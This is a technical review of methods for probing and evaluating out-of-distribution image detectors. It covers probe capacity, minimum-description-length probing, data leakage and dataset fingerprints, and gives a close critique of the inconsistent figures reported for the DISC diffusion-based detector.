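Hewitt and Liang favour probes that have little capacity to memorise. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, because its lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound on the information in the representation. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and the representation containing the information, since a probe can't extract what isn't there.

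Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by this argument, a language model's vectors have no more information about grammar than the original sentence, because processing can't add information. Likewise, a detector's output has no more information about the shift than the original image. A strong network trained directly on the images could probably tell mirrored cars from butterflies, and a probe might do the same from a statistic vector that preserves nearly everything about an image. With a powerful enough probe, the test would then measure how well the images can be classified, and the detector's contribution would be hard to see. The problem is smaller for single scores, because they discard so much of the information in the image.

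Pimentel and colleagues therefore compare a representation with a simplified version of itself and call the difference in information the gain. For part-of-speech tags, the language model BERT gave a higher information estimate than a word-identity baseline in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT had at most 12% more information than the baseline. The equivalent for a detector is to compare a statistic vector with a single score computed from it. The true gain can't be negative, but its estimate can be, because the estimate is the difference between two imperfect cross-entropies.

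A bigger probe sometimes makes little difference. In one set of models in *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe scored 0.961 and a network with one hidden layer scored 0.969. In another set, the network did worse than the linear probe, at 0.525 against 0.560. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) tested whether a vision model's poor results on intense cases were due to a weak linear probe. A two-layer network and a small Transformer also had much higher errors on those cases, so limited probe capacity did not fully explain the poor results.

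The choice of probe depends on what the accuracy is for. A linear probe measures whether the family is easy to read from the detector's output, while a strong probe better estimates the highest accuracy that output allows. A team that plans to route flagged images with a network should test that network. Reporting both probes adds little computation, since training them takes far less than running a diffusion model on every image.

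### Description length and learning curves

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that also counts the effort needed to reach it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the detector's outputs, but only Alice has the family labels. The measure is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels. Sending n labels from K equally likely families takes n log₂ K bits if she ignores the outputs, but a probe can shorten the message if the outputs predict the labels.

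In the "online" version, Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. Both then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the predicted probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label of each later input.

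Here is an invented example with 800 images from five families. The last two columns give the average bits per label for two detectors:

| Labels sent | Training images available | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total bits | | 772 | 1,012 |

Sending all the labels without a probe would take 1,858 bits. The two detectors are equally good by the last block, but X has the shorter code because its probe needs fewer examples.

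Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's control task. At ELMo's lowest layer, their probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random task in eight of ten probe settings, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten. A second version, the variational code, includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and gave similar results. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) also uses description-length probes.

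A short code means that the labels follow an easily learned pattern, but not necessarily the pattern of interest. Handwritten digits are white on black, so their labels take few bits to encode regardless of what the detector reveals about new classes. The total code length also depends on the order of the images, so it makes sense to average it over several random orders.

The same training runs give a learning curve, which plots held-out accuracy against the number of training images. If the curve is still rising at the full sample size, the probe could probably reach a higher accuracy with more images. If two detectors' curves cross, their ranking depends on how many labelled images are available. For an operator with 20 images of a new fault, the left end of the curve is the most relevant.

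### Keeping versions of an image together

The FGSM, flip and occlusion families of Jaziri and colleagues all consist of altered CIFAR-10 photographs. If a benchmark includes all three versions of each photograph and a random 80% of the images are used for training, about 96% of the altered test images will have another version of the same photograph in the training set. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test set is available during training.

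Leakage usually inflates accuracy. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* gives an example in which a classifier uses walking speed to diagnose Parkinson's disease in four people. The healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second and the patients at 0.6 and 0.2. If recordings of each person are in both the training and test sets, the classifier recognises everyone by speed and is right every time. Its accuracy on people it has never seen is about 50%.

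In that example each person has one diagnosis, so recognising the person reveals the label. Here the versions of a photograph have different labels, so leakage can lower accuracy. A probe that copies the label of the most similar training image will mislabel a mirrored car as "FGSM" if the closest image is the attacked version of the same car. Yen found this effect in a probe trained on pairs of near-identical texts with opposite labels. Accuracy was 0.244, well below chance, with a random split that could separate pairs, and 0.56 with a split that kept them together.

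It is hard to predict whether putting versions of the same photograph in both the training and test sets will raise or lower a probe's accuracy. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, tested classifiers for Alzheimer's disease and for epileptic seizures on recordings of brain activity. Putting segments from the same person in both the training and test sets strongly inflated accuracy on both tasks, even though every epilepsy patient had seizure and non-seizure segments, so a patient's identity did not determine the label. An image benchmark clearly risks inflated accuracy if it makes several versions of a photograph within one family of shift, such as five levels of blur, because these versions share both the photograph and the label.

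The remedy is to split the original photographs first and keep all versions of each one in the same set. Photographs can also have near-duplicates. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found images shared between the training and test sets of every dataset it examined, with up to 10% leakage. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of hardware photographs, computes a 64-bit summary of each image's appearance and groups images that differ from a central image in at most six bits. This grouping usually puts augmented copies with their source image. The share of test images with a group member in the training set was 0 when the team split by group and 0.75 when they split images at random. Such a summary would often fail to match a mirrored copy to its source, so a benchmark should also record which photograph each version came from.

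Grouping does not always change the result much. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, keeping all variants of a problem together changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 for each of five models. Jaziri and colleagues do not report how they split the images for their probe or how many images each family had, so we cannot tell how much, or in which direction, any leakage affected their supervised accuracies.

Applying every transformation to the same photographs also helps. If most occluded images showed ships and most mirrored ones showed cars, a probe could name the family from the object. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured a similar effect with probes for a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service. In the training data, opinions of service and food agreed 90% of the time. Among probes within 0.01 AUROC of the best for one language model, rewriting only the comments on food moved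 the service score by 46% to 89% of the gap between good and bad service. Accuracy did not reliably indicate which probes were affected. When the two opinions were unrelated in the training data, the score moved by 2% to 28% of that gap.

### Balanced accuracy and confusion matrices

A confusion matrix counts how often the probe gives each answer for each true family. In this invented example, each family has 100 test images:

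| True family | FGSM | Flip | Occlusion | Butterflies | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40 | 35 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Flip | 35 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 20 | 20 | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| Butterflies | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0 |
| MNIST | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The probe names the family correctly for 320 of the 500 images, an accuracy of 0.64. Most of its errors confuse the three families of altered photographs with one another. It tells covariate from semantic shift correctly for 470 images, an accuracy of 0.94. A probe that regularly mistook butterflies for attacked cars could also have an overall accuracy of 0.64, but a system using it might discard or denoise images that it should set aside for labelling.

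Unequal family sizes distort this accuracy as they do clustering accuracy. With 1,000 digits instead of 100 and the same error rates, it rises to 0.87, while balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each family, stays at 0.64. With k families, a probe that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 1/k, however common that answer is. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses balanced accuracy for its probes and gives rarer classes more weight during training so that the probe does not learn to favour the common ones.

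The columns show how often each of the probe's labels is correct, which matters to anyone who acts on those labels. Of the 100 images that the probe labels "FGSM", only 40 are adversarial. That share would be much lower in a stream where attacks are rare, the same base-rate problem as with the detector's false alarms earlier.

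## The DISC experiment and its numbers

Jaziri and colleagues measured AUROC, clustering accuracy and supervised accuracy on the same detector outputs. They compared DISC (Diffusion-based Statistical Characterization), which outputs a long vector of statistics, with ten detectors that each output a single score. A probe trained on DISC's vector classified OOD families far more accurately than a probe trained on any one score. On CIFAR-10, a probe trained on all ten scores joined into one vector did almost as well as the DISC probe, but on ImageNet the DISC probe was still much more accurate.

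### How DISC builds its vector

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out in *DUO* that reconstruction error can be misleading, because a diffusion model trained on ID images, though expected to restore those images best, may restore OOD images equally well or even better. They add a second signal, the sensitivity of the model's internal features, which raised the average AUROC by about six points over the strongest alternatives.

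DISC measures the reconstruction in several ways. Earlier work on satellite images suggests why this might help identify the kind of shift. *Detecting Out Of Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (Le Bellier, 2024) used a perceptual distance to tell images taken after a disaster from earlier ones, and pixel error to pick out the flooded areas among the later images.

DISC processes an image x as follows:

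1. Add random noise ε at level t, giving xₜ = √αₜ x + √(1 − αₜ) ε. The constant αₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise increases.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise, giving a reconstruction x̂ₜ.
3. Compare the images with several measures.
4. Repeat at other noise levels, 20 in total for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and join all the results into one vector.

When little noise is added to an image, the model only has to restore fine detail. A lot of noise leaves only the rough layout, and the model fills in the rest from what it learned in training. An image with normal texture but an unfamiliar layout could therefore look ordinary at one noise level and strange at another.

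The measures fall into five groups:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and texture within small windows, here 11 × 11 pixels.
- LPIPS, a perceptual distance, runs both images through a trained network and compares the features. The network here is AlexNet, an early image classifier.
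- Local complexity describes the diffusion model's behaviour around the noisy image. A network with ReLU units divides its input space into regions separated by flat boundaries, and this measure counts the boundaries close to the image. Many boundaries mean that small changes to the image can alter the network's internal response.
- Texture and frequency measures use histograms. Local binary patterns record which neighbours of each pixel are brighter than it, and wavelets split an image into coarse and fine components.

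For the last group, DISC compares the two images' histograms by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ h log(h/ĥ), which is 0 when the histograms are identical. Suppose half of the noisy image's pixels fall in each of two bins, while the denoised image has 90% in the first and 10% in the second. The divergence is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51.

Jaziri and colleagues include these simple histograms because learned measures can miss some changes. A network trained to ignore texture or slight warping produces similar features for images that differ only in those respects, so the distance between those features can be small. In *Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models*, Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues (2025) also treat the denoising process as a source of information about both texture and meaning.

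If each of six measures contributes one number per noise level, the vector has 120 numbers for CIFAR-10 and 60 for ImageNet. The exact length depends on how many wavelet components the team kept.

There are two descriptions of step 3 in the paper. The definition of DISC compares the noisy image with its reconstruction, while the implementation details compare the original image with the reconstruction for MSE, SSIM and LPIPS. These are different quantities. In the simpler notation where xₜ = x + σε, an ideal denoiser satisfies

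x̂ₜ − xₜ = σ² ∇ log p(xₜ),

where p is the density of noisy ID images. The distance between the noisy and denoised images therefore measures how steeply that density changes around xₜ. The distance between the original and the reconstruction measures how much the model failed to recover.

For ID data and an ideal denoiser, the mean squared distances from the denoised image to the original and to the noisy image add up to the noise variance σ². If the variance is 1 and the average reconstruction error is 0.05, the mean squared distance between the noisy and denoised images is 0.95, nearly all of it from the noise that DISC added. Anyone reimplementing DISC would have to choose between the two versions, which could give different results.

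### Three tests and a joined baseline

DISC uses an isolation forest to turn its vector into a detection score. The forest is a collection of random trees trained only on ID vectors. Each tree repeatedly picks a statistic and a random value at which to split the data. An unusual vector tends to end up alone after a few splits. For example, if almost all ID images have an MSE between 0.01 and 0.03, a single split at 0.05 isolates an image at 0.08. The score is higher when the average number of splits is lower, and the AUROC measures how well the score separates ID from OOD images.

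Jaziri and colleagues then use k-means and a probe with two hidden layers to test whether the full vector separates the OOD families. For each of the ten baselines, both methods receive only the detector's single score. To check whether DISC did better only because it supplied more numbers, they also run both methods on a vector of all ten baseline scores. They report no AUROC for this joined vector, although an isolation forest could have produced one.

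Each result is a mean and standard deviation over five random seeds. The baseline classifiers were already trained and stayed fixed, so the standard deviations do not include variation from retraining them.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results

| Detector | CIFAR-10: AUROC | Clustering | Supervised | ImageNet: AUROC | Clustering | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.826 | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.502 | 0.192 | 0.202 |
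| Energy | 0.819 | 0.416 | 0.431 | 0.506 | 0.233 | 0.235 |
| ViM | 0.802 | 0.425 | 0.441 | 0.545 | 0.204 | 0.205 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.494 | 0.496 | 0.640 | 0.187 | 0.190 |
| Mahalanobis with ODIN | 0.838 | 0.486 | 0.529 | 0.653 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| Ten scores joined | – | 0.491 | 0.708 | – | 0.234 | 0.337 |
| Diffusion, MSE only | 0.753 | 0.397 | 0.382 | 0.650 | 0.328 | 0.391 |
| DISC | 0.826 | 0.512 | 0.713 | 0.740 | 0.478 | 0.620 |

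On CIFAR-10, DISC is a good detector, but entropy (0.829) and both versions of the Mahalanobis distance have a higher AUROC.

DISC's supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 0.005 higher than that of the joined scores. Each has a standard deviation of 0.018, so the difference gives no good reason to prefer DISC for naming these families. The clustering accuracies differ by 0.021, which is about one standard deviation for the joined scores and two for DISC.

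Joining the scores accounts for most of the improvement over single detectors. The best single score has a supervised accuracy of 0.529, and the joined vector reaches 0.708 without a diffusion model. The scores overlap in what they measure, but they evidently differ enough for a probe to combine them usefully. K-means gains nothing from the extra scores, since it does slightly better with the Mahalanobis distance alone. (The joined vector still has far fewer numbers than DISC's, so it is only a partial control for vector size.)

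On ImageNet, DISC's supervised accuracy is 0.283 higher than that of the joined scores, with standard deviations below 0.02, and its clustering accuracy is about twice as high. The diffusion model helps even when MSE is the only measure, with an accuracy of 0.391 against 0.337 for the joined scores. Adding the other measures raises accuracy by another 0.23. Part of DISC's lead may come from weak baselines, because the team shrank the ImageNet images to 64 × 64 pixels and the classifier's scores separated them poorly from OOD images.

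### Detection on each ImageNet set

AUROC differs widely between OOD sets, which the averages don't show. ImageNet-A contains photographs of ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, and ImageNet-O contains photographs of other classes that it assigns to ImageNet classes with high confidence. ImageNet-C contains corrupted images.

| OOD set | DISC | MSE only | Local binary patterns only | Mahalanobis | Energy |
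|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.607 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.475 | 0.592 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.658 | 0.611 | 0.601 | 0.671 | 0.561 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.557 | 0.530 | 0.555 | 0.512 | 0.516 |
| Mirrored ImageNet | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.494 | 0.482 | 0.564 |
| Occluded ImageNet | 0.767 | 0.482 | 0.898 | 0.718 | 0.510 |
| Butterflies | 0.939 | 0.983 | 0.638 | 0.867 | 0.436 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.801 | 0.558 | 0.956 | 0.751 | 0.154 |
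| MNIST | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.643 | 0.826 |
| Mean of the eight | 0.728 | 0.650 | 0.710 | 0.640 | 0.520 |

Energy has an AUROC of 0.154 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.826 on MNIST digits. It ranks most CIFAR-10 images as more familiar than a typical ImageNet photograph and most digits as less familiar. Energy therefore separates both sets from ImageNet fairly well, but because it does so in opposite directions, the two AUROCs average 0.49, about what random guessing would give. A detector that flagged both unusually low and unusually high energies could use both signals.

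The MSE column has an example of the failure that Javid and colleagues describe. Photographs with black rectangles have a slightly lower restoration error than usual, probably because a flat black area has no detail to get wrong, and the AUROC is 0.482. Local binary patterns detect the same images with an AUROC of 0.898. MSE does better on butterflies, with an AUROC of 0.983 compared with 0.638 for local binary patterns.

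Combining the measures prevents the worst failures but also lowers the best scores. DISC scores 0.155 lower than local binary patterns alone on CIFAR-10 images and 0.131 lower on occluded images, while its mean is only 0.018 higher. An isolation forest picks statistics to split on at random, which limits the weight of a single very informative statistic. It is trained without OOD examples, so it can't learn to give texture more weight.

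DISC barely detects mirrored photographs (0.507) or corrupted ones (0.557). Weak detection doesn't necessarily lower its supervised accuracy, but a system that first filters inputs by DISC's detection score would rarely pass a mirrored photograph on for classification.

### How many ImageNet families there were

Jaziri and colleagues list five OOD sets for the main ImageNet comparison: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O, ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Several of their numbers do not match the means over these five sets. The comparison gives the Mahalanobis distance an AUROC of 0.640, which is its mean over all eight sets above. Its mean over the five listed sets is 0.610. The AUROC for MSE alone also matches its mean over all eight sets.

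The five clustering accuracies below the floor of 0.20, between 0.176 and 0.193, do not fit it either. An extra class for ID images would lower the floor to 0.167, using all eight sets would lower it to 0.125, and matching clusters on one part of the data while scoring another would remove it. Any of these could explain the clustering results.

The supervised accuracies help to decide between these explanations, because a detector's AUROCs guarantee a minimum type accuracy. For example, a classifier could use the energy score of a randomly chosen ID image as a threshold, labeling OOD images above it "MNIST" and those below it "CIFAR-10". By the definition of AUROC, it would correctly label 82.6% of the digits and 84.6% of the CIFAR-10 images on average over the choice of ID image, and at least one fixed threshold must do as well as the average.

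The rule never names any other family, so with k equally common families its accuracy is (0.826 + 0.846)/k. That is 0.334 for five families. A small network should easily learn a single threshold, yet the reported supervised accuracy for energy is 0.235. For other detectors, the same calculation uses the OOD sets with the highest and lowest AUROC:

| Detector | Minimum with five families | Minimum with five families and ID | Minimum with eight families | Reported accuracy |
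|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.334 | 0.279 | 0.209 | 0.235 |
| ODIN | 0.338 | 0.282 | 0.211 | 0.218 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.255 | 0.213 | 0.174 | 0.190 |
| ReAct | 0.268 | 0.224 | 0.168 | 0.174 |

For all ten single-score detectors, the reported accuracy is below the minimum for five families, with or without an ID class, and above the minimum for eight. A poorly trained probe could fall short of the minimum for one detector, but probably not for all ten. Most likely, the ImageNet tests used eight families and the list of five is out of date. An ID class might have been a ninth. The calculation assumes that the families are equally common, which the paper does not state.

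With eight families, random guessing is right 12.5% of the time, compared with 20% for five, so DISC's supervised accuracy of 0.620 is further above chance than it would be with five. The comparison with the baselines is unaffected as long as DISC was tested on the same families. The AUROC of the MSE-only version suggests that the diffusion-based detectors used all eight sets for detection. DISC's type accuracy can't be checked in the same way, since it exceeds the guaranteed minimum for both five and eight families.

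### Which measures and noise levels contribute

Jaziri and colleagues tested DISC's parts on ImageNet in two ways. They ran k-means and the probe on one measure at a time, and they removed one measure at a time from the full vector:

| Measure | Alone: clustering | Alone: supervised | Without it: clustering | Without it: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.328 | 0.391 | 0.462 | 0.595 |
| SSIM | 0.373 | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.596 |
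| LPIPS | 0.275 | 0.417 | 0.479 | 0.591 |
| Local complexity | 0.315 | 0.488 | 0.489 | 0.617 |
| Local binary patterns | – | – | 0.446 | 0.592 |
| Wavelets | – | – | 0.469 | 0.587 |
| Full vector | 0.478 | 0.620 | 0.491 | 0.620 |

Each measure alone performs well below the full vector, so the measures complement one another. But a measure that does well alone may add little to the others. Local complexity has the second-highest supervised accuracy of the four measures tested alone, yet removing it lowers accuracy by just 0.003, apparently because the remaining measures contain nearly the same information. K-means does slightly better without SSIM, even though SSIM is the best single measure.

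Most of these differences are small. Removing wavelets lowers the supervised result the most, by 0.033, which is about two standard deviations of the full vector's result. Removing MSE, SSIM, LPIPS or local binary patterns lowers it by between 0.025 and 0.029, and these drops are too close together to rank. For clustering, removing local binary patterns causes the largest drop, 0.046.

The noise levels seem to matter less than the variety of measures. With every level, this experiment gave a supervised accuracy of 0.606. The first half of the levels gave 0.580 and the second half 0.599. The best single level gave 0.568, which is higher than the 0.503 that SSIM, the best single measure, reached with all the levels. Clustering accuracy fell by only 0.016 when the team kept just that one level. They chose the level by its results, so the figures for it are slightly optimistic, but an operator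 short of computing power could probably use a few levels and lose little. (The accompanying text gives the loss from using a single level as 3.8 to 8.5 percentage points, whereas the tabulated losses are 1.6 and 3.8.)

Another experiment compared ways of measuring the distance between histograms. For local binary patterns, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, had a supervised accuracy of 0.458, compared with 0.377 for KL. For the finest wavelet level, KL scored 0.478 and an absolute difference scored 0.289. The team used KL for all the histograms, saying that it behaves stably across noise levels, so DISC might improve with a different distance measure for local binary patterns.

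The texture result needs checking, however. The results for local binary patterns are identical to those for plain brightness histograms in all four comparisons, to four decimal places and including the standard deviations. Two such different statistics are unlikely to agree that closely by chance, so one set of numbers is probably a copy of the other.

### Results on tables of data

Jaziri and colleagues also tried DISC on ADBench, a collection of tabular anomaly-detection datasets, such as medical measurements and network traffic. Perceptual and texture measures don't apply to tabular data, so the vector combines MSE with a check on whether the reconstruction preserves the order of the feature values by size. For example, if a row's third value is larger than its seventh, it should still be larger after denoising.

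DISC had the highest average AUROC, 0.860. The same diffusion model reached 0.850 with MSE and an isolation forest, and 0.641 with MSE alone as the score. Nearly all of the gain over MSE alone therefore came from the isolation forest, and the order check added about 0.01. An isolation forest applied directly to the data scored 0.763.

The paper gives separate results for 19 datasets, but its average ranks are fractions consistent with averaging over 39. On the 19, DISC averages 0.90 and the plain isolation forest 0.72. If there were 39 in all, the overall averages imply about 0.82 and 0.80 on the other 20, so the published results would favour DISC much more than the unpublished ones. Some individual results are also surprising. On a yeast dataset, DISC scores 0.997 and the other 12 methods all score below 0.46, a gap large enough to justify checking the setup before drawing conclusions from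 it.

These tests measure only anomaly detection. The team illustrates the types of anomaly with two-dimensional maps of the vectors. Artificial anomalies form separate clusters in these maps, and real ones lie closer to the normal data. Such maps can distort distances, and the team reports no accuracy for classifying anomalies by type.

### Other disagreements between the reported figures

Several ImageNet figures differ from one part of the paper to another:

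| Quantity | Reported values |
|---|---|
| DISC, mean AUROC | 0.740 and 0.728 |
| DISC, clustering accuracy | 0.478 and 0.491 |
| DISC, supervised accuracy | 0.620, 0.606 and 0.721 |
| Noise steps in the diffusion model | 3,000 and 4,000 |

The higher AUROC matches neither the mean over eight sets nor the mean over five, which is 0.722. The supervised accuracy of 0.721 comes from the comparison of divergences. It may be a CIFAR-10 result, since it is close to DISC's 0.713 on that dataset, but the clustering accuracy reported with it is identical to the ImageNet figure. The standard deviation of that clustering accuracy is 0.0005 in the comparison of divergences and 0.0194 in the main comparison.

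Some of the baselines' average AUROCs are also slightly wrong if they are meant to cover the eight sets. For example, ViM's results average 0.562, but the paper gives 0.545. The error is at most 0.017 for any baseline.

These disagreements don't change the main result on ImageNet. Even the lowest figures for DISC are well above the best baseline AUROC of 0.653 and the joined scores' clustering accuracy of 0.234 and supervised accuracy of 0.337. But they do affect finer comparisons. The full vector's supervised accuracy differs by 0.014 between two of the experiments, which is about half the loss from removing a typical measure. A later method that scored 0.65 on ImageNet could also be better or worse than DISC, depending on which figure is right.

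The CIFAR-10 results are harder to check because the paper gives AUROCs for individual OOD sets only on ImageNet. The implementation details list a sixth CIFAR-10 family, images rotated by 90 degrees, which is missing from the main comparison. Including it would lower the chance level from 0.20 to 0.17, but would not change the near-tie between DISC and the joined scores if both were tested on the same families.

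The published version appeared in May 2026 in the proceedings of AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. Its abstract makes the same claims as the preprint's and contains no numbers, so it does not show which values are final. Jaziri and colleagues refer readers to a code release for the remaining details, but the proceedings page does not link to one. The evaluation script would show how many families the ImageNet tests used and whether DISC compares its reconstructions with the original images or the noisy ones.

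## Shift type or dataset fingerprint

When a single dataset represents a whole type of shift, a probe can identify the type just by recognising the dataset. MNIST digits are white on black. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them to the 64 × 64 format of the DISC experiment on ImageNet makes them blurry. Other datasets have their own compression settings or ways of framing an object. Any of these properties can act as a fingerprint, which reveals the dataset an image came from but has little to do with the shift that dataset is supposed to represent.

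ImageNet also contains aeroplanes, dogs, trucks and most of the other things CIFAR-10 shows, so the CIFAR-10 images in that experiment differ mainly in resolution rather than class. That may be why a texture measure alone detected them so easily.

A probe that identifies OOD families can legitimately use fingerprints, because each family is defined as one dataset or one transformation. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that the detector's output reveals the type of shift.

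### How easily networks recognise a dataset

For a game called "Name That Dataset" in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets. It named the source of new images correctly 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Some datasets had more city scenes and others more countryside, so they repeated the test with only cropped cars from five datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech's cars mostly faced sideways, for example, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars. Such differences can make a classifier less accurate on other datasets. The average precision of car classifiers fell from 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on to 27.5% on the others.

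The problem persists in larger and more varied datasets. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a modern network to identify which of three huge web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, an image came from. They used a million training images and 10,000 test images from each. The network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC alone and treated them as separate datasets. A network could memorise small samples, but its accuracy on new images stayed at chance, so the three collections must really differ.

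In a result especially relevant to probes, they froze a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only a linear classifier on its features. The classifier identified which of the three collections an image came from with 76.2% accuracy, although the network had not been trained on any of them.

### Which cues identify a dataset

To find out what distinguishes the three collections, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, removed most of the information from the images and trained a new network on what was left:

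| Information left | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0 |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| Map of which object is where | 69.8 |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8 |
| Average colour | 48.5 |

They concluded that the collections differ a good deal in meaning and in the shapes of objects. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, blame resolution instead. The collections contain files of different sizes, and resizing them all to 224 × 224 pixels leaves different traces. Their classifiers assigned between 75% and 83% of meaningless 100 × 100 pixel textures to DataComp, where that size is common. Shrinking every image to 112 × 112 before enlarging it to 224 × 224 cut accuracy from about 85% to about 70%. Networks trained only on the difference between an image and its resized copy reached 88% to 89%, better than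 networks trained on the images themselves.

These experiments establish that resizing traces matter, but they don't rule out that content matters too. The difference images still contain edges and lettering, and shrinking images to 112 × 112 removes real detail as well as traces. Liu and He had already reduced images to 64 × 64 and still reached 78.4%, though with a hundred times as many training images. The collection can also be identified from captions alone, which contain no pixels, almost twice as often as chance. Most likely both kinds of cue are strong, and a network uses whichever helps.

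The balance also varies between fields. On chest X-rays, *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that pixel intensity and texture revealed which dataset an image came from, and that anatomy hardly mattered.

Saleknia and Sabokrou recommend clustering as a remedy, because k-means has no labels to push it towards superficial cues. They enlarged DataComp images with a super-resolution model, which doesn't change the content, and tried to separate the results from the originals using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. A linear probe was right 77% of the time and k-means 50%. But this result depends on the features. DINOv2's training tends to make its features insensitive to changes of scale and colour, whereas DISC's vector is mostly pixel errors and texture measures, so k-means could easily form clusters around a fingerprint in that vector.

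Comparisons between existing collections always mix many cues. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, isolated image processing by assigning it at random, so a photograph's subject gave no clue to how it had been processed. They tested 47 frozen networks. For the most sensitive, a linear classifier identified the level of JPEG compression (out of six), sharpening (out of three) or resizing (out of three) with over 80% accuracy. These changes can be too subtle for people to see.

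*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, varied how closely processing was tied to content. It assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, applied that setting to a chosen share of the class's training images, and used random settings for the rest. As that share rose, the network became more accurate on test images processed in the same way and less accurate on the ordinary test images. A benchmark that takes its training and test images from the same datasets is like the test on images processed in the same way, so using the shortcut raises the score.

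### Separating new classes from changed appearance

Many OOD sets change the classes and the appearance at once. Wang and colleagues separate the two by dividing an image's attributes into semantic ones, which determine its class, and covariate ones, which can vary freely within a class. The shape of a bird's beak may be semantic, while the background behind the bird is covariate. They then chose datasets that change mainly one kind:

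- For semantic shift, ImageNet-SSB takes its unseen classes from the larger ImageNet collection from which the 1,000 standard classes also come. CUB-SSB divides a collection of 200 bird species into seen and unseen ones. Both have an easy and a hard half, depending on how closely the unseen classes resemble the seen ones.
- For covariate shift, they used the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C and the artistic renditions of ImageNet classes in ImageNet-R. Waterbirds pastes birds from CUB onto new backgrounds.

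The AUROCs below are for two scores on a standard ResNet-50, with the easy half first where there are two:

| Shift | Test set | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | ImageNet-C | 64.6 | 68.1 |
| Covariate | ImageNet-R | 80.5 | 87.0 |
| Covariate | Waterbirds | 81.7 / 75.3 | 82.5 / 74.6 |
| Semantic | ImageNet-SSB | 80.2 / 75.0 | 79.8 / 75.0 |
| Semantic | CUB-SSB | 88.1 / 79.4 | 88.8 / 79.1 |

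Energy beats maximum softmax probability by 2.5 points on average under covariate shift and ties it under semantic shift. But the dataset matters more than the type of shift. Energy's averages for the two types are less than three points apart, while its results on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R differ by 19 points.

Wang and colleagues also tested Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on a set of example outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, it raised the average AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 93.4 to 98.6. It made detection worse on the larger benchmark, where using scenes as the example outliers lowered the maximum logit's AUROC from 77.3 to 71.2 on covariate shift and from 84.1 to 80.8 on semantic shift. They found that the method works better when the example outliers are closer to the test outliers. Its near-perfect results on CIFAR-10 were therefore due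 in large part to a chance match between the two, and a probe trained on the test datasets has an even closer match.

Their study also suggests a way to spot low-level differences. In a network trained on some of the CIFAR-10 classes, images of the remaining classes produced unusual activations only in the later layers. House numbers, which come from another dataset, produced them in the early layers too. Early layers respond mostly to edges and texture, so a difference there points to the image statistics rather than the class.

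This separation reduces the information the source provides but doesn't eliminate it. ImageNet-R contains many drawings and paintings, so a probe that detects brushwork could appear to detect covariate shift.

### BROAD's matched control set

CoComageNet, BROAD's set of multiple-label images, raises the same problem. Its images all come from COCO, whose photographs differ from ImageNet's in angle, distance and brightness, and a detector might respond to any of these differences rather than to the multiple labels.

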